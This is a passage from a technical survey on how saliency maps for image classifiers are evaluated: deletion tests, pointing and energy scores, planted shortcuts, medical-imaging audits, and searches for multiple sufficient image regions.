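Kuturin and colleagues had run the same test on the earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No map beat the random one on these photographs. On generated images, two of the 13 methods with usable maps beat it, about as many as chance would produce across the 26 comparisons. The earlier detector gave almost every edited photograph a similar negative score, which left little variation for a map to explain. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the detector.

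On the earlier detector, they also replaced deleted areas with the mean colour instead of a blur. The region ensemble's advantage changed from −0.835 to +1.798, and the advantage of the map made by blurring single superpixels changed from −0.755 to +2.359. The intervals for all four values include zero, so the change of sign is not firm evidence that the methods work with one replacement and fail with the other. A few photographs also had a large influence on the averages. With the mean colour, the superpixel map had a high average advantage but beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs.

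This check was not repeated on the final detector. The region ensemble's gains of 0.155 and 0.059 therefore apply only to blurred replacements, which favour methods that use blur to produce their maps, including occlusion and most of the region ensemble. To support a claim about a region, an analyst should test at least one replacement that was not used to find it.

#### Finding the edit is a different task

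The region ensemble overlapped best with the edited areas, at 0.466, but the central blob scored almost the same, at 0.462. The edge map was best at placing its highest-scoring point inside the edit, doing so in 65% of the photographs, compared with 60.5% for occlusion. Large edits tend to cover the centre of a photograph, which helps the blob. On the eight largest edits, the blob scored 0.925 and the ensemble 0.743, but on 58 small edits the ensemble scored higher, with 0.336 to the blob's 0.290.

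The outlines are imperfect because they mark the area that the editing tool was asked to change. For one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the outline, compared with about 1% or less for the other two. Kuturin and colleagues therefore use the overlap results to compare methods, not as absolute scores.

The maps also ranked differently on overlap and deletion. Occlusion was one of the best methods in the deletion test but had a modest overlap of 0.256. Another method, which divides the encoder's final output among the patches, passed the deletion test on both sets of images but overlapped with the edits less than the random map did. The central blob overlapped well but failed the deletion test. An analyst can't predict one result from the other, because a detector may respond to traces outside the edited object or to only a small part of it.

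Kuturin and colleagues would show users the region ensemble, but only "as a localiser, not an explanation". They also tested file formats by saving photographs in eight different ways. For 33% of the photographs, at least one of these ways changed the final detector's verdict. Compression affects the whole file, so if a verdict depends on it, no highlighted region can show the user why the detector rejected the photograph.

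## Whether the region matches evidence whose location is known

Deletion tests have to alter the image, but researchers who already know where the evidence is can compare the saliency map with that location instead. Many use the outline of the object a person would point to. XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, for example, came from such a comparison. Others use evidence they know the model relies on, usually because they planted it. Both comparisons produce an overlap score, so they are easy to confuse, but an object's outline is a good target only if the model uses the object.

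Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that nobody can guarantee that a classifier relies on the labelled object in an ordinary photograph. Classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and have labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". If a cow fills 20% of a photograph and a classifier gets the label "cow" entirely from the grass, scoring saliency maps by how much of their total falls on the cow would rank the only correct map last. That map would score zero, while a map that gives every pixel the same value, without using the model, would score 20%, and a central blob would probably score higher still.

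*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about text classifiers. Researchers can show what a model relies on by planting words and verifying that the model uses them, but not by having people mark words as evidence.

### Pointing at the object

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated object. The test suits single-region reports because it depends only on that pixel. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues used it to compare 13 attribution methods on eight networks, all with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the tightest rectangle around each object as the target.

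On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92. However, the rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. Objects also tend to be near the middle of a photograph, which favours maps that highlight the centre.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also used an energy-based version with the exact outline of the object. With $A_i$ as the absolute score of pixel $i$, it measures the share of the map's total that falls on the object:

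$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

A random map scores 0.18 here because the objects cover 18% of the image on average. The table compares the two tests for Grad-CAM and VarGrad, the variance-based version of SmoothGrad.

| | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, pointing | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
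| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

When scored against exact outlines, Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, and none of the six methods scored this way exceeds 0.60 on any network. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

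Half of a map isn't necessarily wrong when it scores 0.5, because the network may use the object's surroundings. Grad-CAM's maps also start from a 7 × 7 grid on several of these networks, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and cells at the object's edge extend beyond it. For gradient methods, taking absolute values adds evidence against the class to the total. A map can also have half its energy off the object and still peak on it. For a single-region report, a better test would be whether the peak lies inside the object's exact outline, where a random point would fall only about 18% of the time.

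#### Rankings that change with the network

A method's pointing score on one network poorly predicts its score on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the scores of several methods on ResNet-50 are only 0.01 apart. But Grad-CAM's drop from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, where it scored lower than a random point, is far too large to be noise.

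EfficientViT uses a form of attention that takes less computation and gives every position access to the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that activity was spread much more evenly across its last feature map than across Swin-B's, and they think this is why Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place. The feature map still has a grid, so the software runs normally and gives the user no warning.

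The benchmark can't show whether the methods that find the object also identify what the network uses. Nishankar and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores given to groups of pixels and the effect of altering those pixels, but every average correlation was close to zero (between −0.072 and 0.085), and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). They limit this conclusion to the standard settings they used.

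Overlap with objects is still a common measure for saliency maps. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) scores fifteen methods on nine measures, three of which compare maps with the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs and pictures of pets.

#### Stable maps and useful maps

Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much each map changes when the image changes slightly, using three altered copies per image. Lower values mean a more stable map. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the most stable method, at 0.09, but its pointing score was 0.64, about the same as a random point. Its maps were nearly flat, and maps that hardly respond to anything would be stable whether or not they marked the right region.

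Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, while VarGrad averaged 0.86 on PVT-v2 and 73.5 on Swin-B. A few images account for much of these averages. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the Grad-CAM++ test on 100 images, ViT-B/16 had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a worst case of 523. They trace the extreme values to the method's weights, which are calculated by dividing by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch influences the class score. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 Grad-CAM++ maps had the same value everywhere, so they had no top region.

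Scores also depended on the software. Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main benchmark but 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation and read the network at a specified point in its last block.

### Scenes built around a known answer

Arras and colleagues wanted images in which the background could not help the network answer, so they used computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, a collection of questions about simple solid shapes on a plain grey surface. Each scene has 3 to 10 randomly placed objects. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the answer depends on one object, and the program that draws the scene records exactly which pixels belong to it. There are 39,761 such questions, and the network answers 98.2% of them correctly.

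They scored each map by the share of its energy that falls on the target object, as in the energy-based pointing game, and by rank accuracy. For a target of $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target. The third column below gives the share of energy on all objects in the scene, including those the question is not about.

| | Energy on the target | Rank accuracy on the target | Energy on all objects |
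|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients almost never marks the background, but about a quarter of its energy falls on objects other than the target. Checking only that the highlight is on an object would therefore overrate the method. Some of that energy may be legitimate, since finding the tiny cyan sphere requires ruling out the other objects. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network may also be uncertain which object is the target. When the network's confidence was very high, LRP's share on the target rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

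Grad-CAM does worst here, although it was one of the best at pointing to objects in photographs. Small targets explain part of this, as its rank accuracy was 0.55 for targets of at least 1,000 pixels. The network's design probably also matters. The question enters the network only after the convolutional layers have processed the image, so the feature maps are the same for every question. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which makes it hard to select one of two similar objects.

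These results are also the opposite of those from the weight test, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues trust their own results more because they changed neither the network nor the images. The two findings are compatible, however, because Guided Backpropagation could mark the right object in this network even if its maps change too little when the weights are random.

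Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that best matched the known answers. This makes every method look better than it would in use, because someone explaining an ordinary photograph doesn't have the answers needed to choose the best version. Integrated Gradients, for example, reached 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black image.

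#### Birds with removable parts

CLEVR-XAI can show whether a map marks the right object, but not whether it ranks the parts of that object correctly. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program draws the birds, so it can draw any of them without its beak and keep the scene behind it intact. The training images include birds with missing parts, which removes the usual objection to deletion tests, that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network.

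For each bird, Hesse and colleagues added up the map's scores inside every part, then removed the parts one at a time and recorded how far the logit fell. A faithful map should rank the parts in the same order as these falls. They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all of them were weak at this. The maps tended to mark important areas but did not reliably show how important each was. This is a serious problem for a report that names a single region, because it depends entirely on which area ranks first. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, as it did in the 2026 benchmark.

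The test may cause part of the failure. Removing one part at a time gives a fair ranking only if the network treats the parts separately, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks might not. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible part combinations exist as species, so two or three parts may be enough to identify a bird, and one part can make up for the loss of another. Another of their tests therefore accepts any set of parts that would identify the species and measures how much of the best-matching set the map marks.

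#### Photographs in a grid, shapes in a crowd

A simpler way to control the location is to place several real photographs side by side, only some of which show the target class. Fresz and colleagues did this with two-by-two grids. The correct cells are then known without using a drawing program. Hesse and colleagues object that a grid may be unlike the images the network learned from, a problem that also affects deletion tests. Yona and Greenfeld avoided this by training the network on pairs of pictures, but the result then applies to a network built for the test.

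*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a more difficult background, placing circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The crowd is full of edges and small figures but does not predict the shape, so any saliency assigned to it counts as an error. Many of the shapes are very small, so methods that produce large blobs do badly. The paper concludes that it can "reasonably assume" that the network bases its decision on the shape. This assumption is sensible, but it rests on how the data were made, and a direct test of the trained network would be stronger evidence.

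### Whether a map reveals a planted shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps. Researchers can test this well because they can plant a shortcut, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the map marks it.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a white 5 × 5 pixel square to the top-left corner of every training image of a car, and never to images of cats. On test images with the square, the gradient map marked the corner in 96% of cases and Grad-CAM in 100%. On images without it, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient. A highlight on the empty corner could be correct, because the missing square is evidence that the picture shows a cat, but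 a user would probably dismiss it as an error.

The book concludes that such maps can expose a shortcut, "but only if you know to check". An obvious square in a fixed place is also one of the easiest shortcuts to find.

#### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each case they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding this signal to images of other classes switched the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

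They then compared maps by SSIM, on which identical maps score 1. The table shows the results for bone age and the hospital tag. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
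| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can mark a visible tag when the network relies on it. In the second row, the maps look fairly similar to the ideal map even though the network ignores the tag, which suggests that the methods can raise false alarms. For dog breeds, the gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A sharp-edged tag may attract high scores in any network. The measure could also inflate these figures, since the ideal map is dark nearly everywhere and any map with large dark areas will resemble it.

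The third row concerns an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. If the two networks' maps look alike, they will give the engineer no reason for suspicion. Guided Backpropagation clearly fails here, at 0.75. The other three methods' maps do change, but the engineer has no normal network to compare with, so would not know that the map ought to look different. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the test images contained the blur.

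#### What people make of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a model before. Only some knew beforehand that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median answers.

| | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
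|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named-concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps were a little more cautious about the faulty network, but their median answer was only neutral, with or without the warning. The only group to reject the faulty network had received the warning and seen results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as the tag, influences a class. TCAV results are labelled with the suspected cause, whereas people viewing a heatmap have to work out what the bright pixels show.

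*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation. Its argument concerns whether explanations contain information about a shortcut, and a person looking at one map may still miss that information even if it is there.

#### Shortcuts that one map cannot show

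Whatever the attribution method, a saliency map of a single image cannot show a shortcut whose visual cue is missing from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to the training photographs for a classifier trained to recognise sheep. When the classifier misclassified a sheep without the patch, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, although the error came from the pattern in the training data. The paper then mapped the training images that most influenced the prediction, and those maps marked the patch.

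Other shortcuts are in the image but mean nothing to a viewer. Networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't identify the features they use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* therefore compares its region rankings across a whole dataset, using correlations to find regions linked to an attribute such as sex. Hinns and Martens give a related reason for averaging over many images, which is that the explanation of a single image may not reveal a shortcut even when the model uses it consistently.

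An average can miss a shortcut that appears in different places or only in some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) studies how a trained network's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image. It then tests whether intervening inside the network at the places its maps identify changes performance. If it does, that is evidence for the region whether or not anyone recognises the shortcut.

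Most planted evidence is compact, so tests that use it favour methods that return a compact region. Kuturin and colleagues point out that the evidence that a photograph was generated is a texture spread across the image, so no single region can contain it.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

In medicine, experts can outline a disease on the image, and many researchers have treated agreement with the outline as a sign that a map is trustworthy. A 2022 study compared maps with human experts on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well a human expert would match those outlines. All seven attribution methods matched the outlines less closely than the experts did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but the peak of its map fell inside the outline about 29% less often, in relative terms, than the point an expert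 chose. The gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes.

An overlap score cannot distinguish between two possible causes of poor agreement. The map may be wrong about what the classifier uses, or it may correctly show that the classifier uses something other than the disease or device. Either could explain why, in the chest X-rays, Grad-CAM's peak fell on support devices such as tubes and pacemakers only about a third of the time, even though the classifier was very good at detecting them.

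Good agreement is ambiguous as well, particularly if developers train for it. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, added a penalty to the training of chest X-ray classifiers. For each abnormality, the penalty is the share of the bright part of the Grad-CAM map, $G$, that lies outside the radiologists' boxes, $M$:

$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}}$$

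On new X-rays, the share of Grad-CAM energy inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625 for one network and from 0.052 to 0.551 for another. Classification changed much less, with the first network's mean average precision rising from 0.635 to 0.669. The classifiers may have learned to use the disease more, or they may have learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that fit the boxes better while using much the same evidence as before. Faruqui and Dubey say that the improvement is not direct evidence of causal faithfulness. One could test which explanation is right by replacing the area inside the boxes and checking whether the trained classifiers respond more strongly than the originals.

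### An audit of mammograms

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, and can hide them. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, November 2026) tested whether saliency maps are also less reliable for patients with dense breasts. The study used 1,345 images of breasts with cancer from 751 patients, three kinds of convolutional network, and three attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Unlike most studies of this kind, it also measured whether the classifiers used the cancers at all.

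A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. To allow for the size of each lesion, Jaheen also calculated an energy lift, which compares the average score inside the lesion with the average score in the rest of the breast. If $E$ is the lesion's share of the map's energy and $\pi$ its share of the breast's area, the lift is, apart from a small correction that keeps it finite,

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}$$

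A uniform map has a lift of 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit of lift doubles the ratio. A lesion that covers 1.3% of the breast and gets 5% of the energy has a lift of about 2 bits, so its pixels score four times as high, on average, as those in the rest of the breast.

Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts and 44% of those in dense breasts. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so a difference in chance hit rates doesn't explain the gap. The table gives all the gaps, with negative numbers where the maps were worse in dense breasts. The adjusted figures allow for differences in the cases, such as lesion type and size.

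| | Hits per 100 cancers | Adjusted | Energy lift, in bits | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Most of the change in energy lift after adjustment comes from calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks. They made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts, and maps of them scored 1.81 bits lower than maps of solid lumps. After correction for multiple tests, only the adjusted gap in energy lift for occlusion remained significant. Much of that gap came from EfficientNet, one of the three networks, and the gap was no longer significant when Jaheen let the adjustment differ between attribution methods.

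The adjustment may remove too much. If dense tissue makes solid lumps harder to detect, it also changes which lesions get into the dataset, so lesion type there depends partly on density. Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits after adjusting only for factors that density can't influence.

#### The image, the training or the classifier

Jaheen used three controls to find out where the gaps come from. The first is a conspicuity map, made by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one. It marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, without using a classifier. Its energy lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps than the map, but only occlusion's excess over the map's gap, 0.83 bits, was significant after correction.

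As a second control, Jaheen recomputed the maps with random weights, using Grad-CAM on all the classifiers and Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. The gap between dense and non-dense breasts disappeared. The gap must therefore depend on what the networks learned, not only on the shapes in the image.

The third control measures how much a classifier relies on the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion and the 5 mm around it from the surrounding tissue and recorded the fall in the classifier's score for cancer. Jaheen then subtracted the average fall after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, to allow for the effect that filling in any patch might have on the score. A positive result means the classifier relies more on the lesion than on other tissue.

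The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, with a difference of −0.34 on the calibrated logit scale, or −0.24 after adjustment (95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.02). Jaheen added the adjusted analysis later and calls it exploratory. The classifiers were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.755 compared with 0.820. A map that misses a cancer in a dense breast may therefore accurately reflect a classifier that relies less on the cancer.

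A radiologist had already found a lesion in every image in this dataset. The audit therefore includes no cancers that dense tissue hides completely, and those are the cases where an accurate map would help a doctor most.

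## Whether there is only one such region

Tests that compare a saliency map with a known location usually treat one annotated place as the right answer. But a photograph often contains several regions that are each enough to support its label, so reporting only one as decisive leaves out the others. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) found three different regions in a photograph of a goldfinch that each let a VGG network recognise the bird with high confidence. Two ordinary saliency maps of the photograph did not reveal this.

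### Searching a grid for several regions

Shitole and colleagues divide an image into a 7 × 7 grid and look for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They use a beam search that starts with the highest-scoring patches of an existing heatmap, each as a separate candidate. At every step, the search tries adding each of 15 further high-scoring patches to each candidate, runs the classifier on the results and keeps the best few. A candidate that reaches the 90% threshold counts as a sufficient region.

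In the earlier bird picture, either the head alone or the wing and tail together are enough. A beam search that starts from the head and the wing finds the head at once, and finds the wing with the tail one step later. A search that builds only one set would stop at the head.

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For 80% of them, it found a sufficient region of at most 10 of the 49 patches. Within the same limit, patches chosen by Grad-CAM or by the mask optimiser I-GOS were sufficient for only about 50% of the images. The search still uses a heatmap to choose which patches to try, so it can miss a region where all the heatmap's scores are low.

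The program presents its results as a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The levels below show what remains of each region as patches are removed one at a time, with the network's confidence at every step. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%. The graph can also show how pieces of evidence combine. For example, the VGG network labelled one seaside photograph "shopping cart" because of a fence. The fence alone gave a confidence of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, although the reflection was not enough by itself.

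### Searching without a grid

MULTEX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues used on the tennis photograph described earlier, first estimates each pixel's causal responsibility. It divides the image into a few large random pieces instead of using a fixed grid, tests which combinations keep the top label, and splits the useful pieces further. It repeats this from different random divisions, 20 times by default, and combines the results into a map called a "responsibility landscape".

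The program then places a circular window at a random position and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the top label is right, the window contains a sufficient region. The program trims this region by starting from a masked image and adding the window's pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns. If the label is wrong, the program enlarges the window a few times, then moves it towards a neighbouring area with higher average responsibility. Many such searches end on different peaks of the landscape. Finally, the program keeps a set of regions that overlap by no more than the user allows.

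A circular window works well when the evidence is compact. If a label depends on a bird's wing and tail, which are at opposite ends of the picture, a window large enough to cover both may also cover the head. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that regions made of separate pieces are harder for MULTEX to find, though it did find one in a photograph of a partly hidden bus.

### How many regions there could be

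No search can list every minimal sufficient region in general, because there may be exponentially many. Chockler and colleagues prove an upper bound for an image of $n$ pixels:

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

The proof uses the fact that no minimal region can contain another, since the larger one would then not be minimal. Sperner's theorem gives the largest possible number of sets when none of them contains another.

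One can prove the theorem by revealing the $n$ pixels one at a time in random order. Each revealed set contains all the earlier ones, and no minimal region contains another, so at most one minimal region can appear in the sequence. The minimal regions' probabilities of appearing therefore add up to at most 1. The first $k$ pixels are equally likely to be any set of $k$ pixels, so a particular region of that size appears with probability $1/\binom{n}{k}$. This probability is at least $1/\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, because the binomial coefficient is largest in the middle, so there can be at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ minimal regions.

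An entirely green image reaches the bound if the classifier checks only whether at least half the pixels (rounded down) are green. With four pixels, any two are enough, so there are six minimal regions. With 49 patches in place of pixels, there are about 63 trillion.

Yet each of these regions takes up about half the image, so at most two can be disjoint, meaning that they share no patches. The number of regions therefore depends heavily on how much overlap the count allows. The stricter bird classifier from earlier, which needs the head and either the wing or the tail, has two minimal regions, but they overlap because both include the head.

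### How many regions the searches found

Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 disjoint regions per image for their widest search, with two as the most common number. But their table of the distribution shows one region for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%, which makes one the most common number and implies an average of about 1.2. To raise the average to 1.87, the remaining 3% of images would need more than 20 regions each, which would make the variance far larger than the reported 1.01.

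The distribution seems closer to the truth than Shitole and colleagues' summary that images have about two disjoint explanations on average. When Chockler and colleagues ran the same program on VGG-19 and allowed no overlap, 83% of images had exactly one region and the average was about 1.25, so an average of two is probably too high for this network.

Other networks and looser requirements give quite different results. The table shows the share of 3,923 ImageNet photographs with two or more disjoint regions, calculated from Chockler and colleagues' counts. In the first two columns, a region had to keep 90% of the original confidence.

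| | Grid search, 90% | MULTEX, 90% | MULTEX, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32 | 10% | 5% | 31% |

For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, the number of such regions depends on whether a region must preserve only the network's label or also its confidence. Almost every photograph has several separate regions that preserve the label, but only about one in eight has several that also preserve the confidence. Chockler and colleagues conclude that the network needs few pixels to choose a class but many to assign that class high confidence.

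They also write that MULTEX consistently finds more regions than the grid search. At the 90% threshold this is true only for ResNet-50, and the grid search found more for the other two networks. Part of the difference may arise because the grid search accepts regions that keep enough confidence even when the class is not the top label, while MULTEX rejects them. These figures count only the regions each search found, so the true numbers could be higher.

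In the tennis photograph, a piece of the player's shorts was also enough for the label "tennis racket". A tool that ranked the three regions by confidence would report the shorts, while another ranking rule could put a piece of the racket first. Neither report would show how much the shorts matter while the racket is visible. An engineer could investigate that with photographs of players in similar clothes who aren't holding a racket.

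#### From the object to its surroundings

The tennis photograph is only one case, but later regions generally seem to fall outside the object more often. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, trained a small network to draw a mask over an image, then retrained it with a penalty for overlapping the earlier masks. They used this method to explain a ResNet-50's predictions for 752 ImageNet photographs whose objects had been outlined. On average, 68% of the first mask lay on the object, compared with 42% of the second and 30% of the third.

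For one photograph of a boat, some of the five masks covered parts of the boat and others covered sky and water. This is good reason to suspect that the network had learned to associate boats with their usual surroundings. The averages are weaker evidence of such associations, because they don't show how confident the network was when given only the areas in the later masks. The penalty could have pushed some of those masks onto areas that support the label poorly.

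#### Smaller regions or more confident ones

Searches that stop at a fixed threshold also do not show how region size trades off against confidence. *MOXIE* (2026) searches for combinations of segments that keep as much confidence as possible while covering as little of the image as possible. It returns a set of alternatives in which a user can gain confidence only by accepting a larger region. On images of blood cells and skin lesions, the set changed with how the image was divided, even with the same classifier and search procedure. The paper leaves open whether the alternatives correspond to medically distinct evidence. Two regions could differ in their pixels and still show the same feature of a cell.

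### Networks that need one piece and networks that add pieces up

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applied the beam search to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using blur to replace the removed parts of each image. It counted the minimal regions that kept 90% of the confidence, then removed patches from those regions and counted the partial regions that still kept at least 50%.

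| | Regions per image | Patches per region | Partial regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

The regions can overlap, so these counts are much higher than those for disjoint regions. Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers. The distilled version of DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

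Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any one of several small regions makes it confident, and compositional if its confidence builds up gradually from many parts. Convolutional networks and distilled transformers tend to be disjunctive, while ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt tend to be compositional. In a disjunctive network, a small region that gives a complete prediction may be one of ten that would do so. In a compositional network, removing a patch often lowers the confidence only slightly, so the region's exact boundary depends on the 90% threshold and means less.

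The cause seems to be normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, more than attention. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. When Jiang and colleagues switched from layer to batch normalisation, the number of partial regions fell from 3,090 to 673 in a ConvNeXt variant and from 4,276 to 943 in a Swin variant. They suggest that a few large activations can dominate the prediction under batch normalisation.

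The numbers depend heavily on the replacement value. With grey instead of blur, Swin-T had 1,374 partial regions and ConvNeXt-T had 769. Both were still well above the older ResNet-50, which had 234, so the finding about partial evidence still holds. The finding that transformers have fewer and larger regions is less certain, because with grey, Swin-T's regions shrank to 6.99 patches and increased to 10.03 per image, making them smaller and more numerous than ResNet-50's.

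#### Comparing models by one region each

Comparing models is also harder when an image has several sufficient regions. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* used ReX to find the top-ranked minimal region of each photograph for each of 15 models. The average Dice overlap between the regions for the best models of five architectures was only 0.14 to 0.30. In a photograph of a seashell, the region for a ResNet-152 shared no pixels with one found for another model.

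If two models' top regions don't overlap, the models may be using different evidence, or they may both accept either of the two regions and rank them differently. Telling these cases apart requires each model's full list of regions, or a direct test of one model on the other's region.

Jiang and colleagues revealed the pixels that one network's heatmap ranked highest and measured another network's confidence, on a scale where 0 is its confidence for a fully blurred image and 1 is its confidence for the original. Maps made for VGG-19 scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but maps made for ConvNeXt-T scored only 0.65 on VGG-19. ConvNeXt-T, the newer network, apparently recognises most of what the older VGG-19 uses, as well as some things that VGG-19 doesn't.

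### More regions, better predictions

The number of regions also gives some indication of whether a prediction is right. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) defines "minimal sufficient views" as a set of disjoint minimal regions that each keep the top label, where replacing all of them changes that label.

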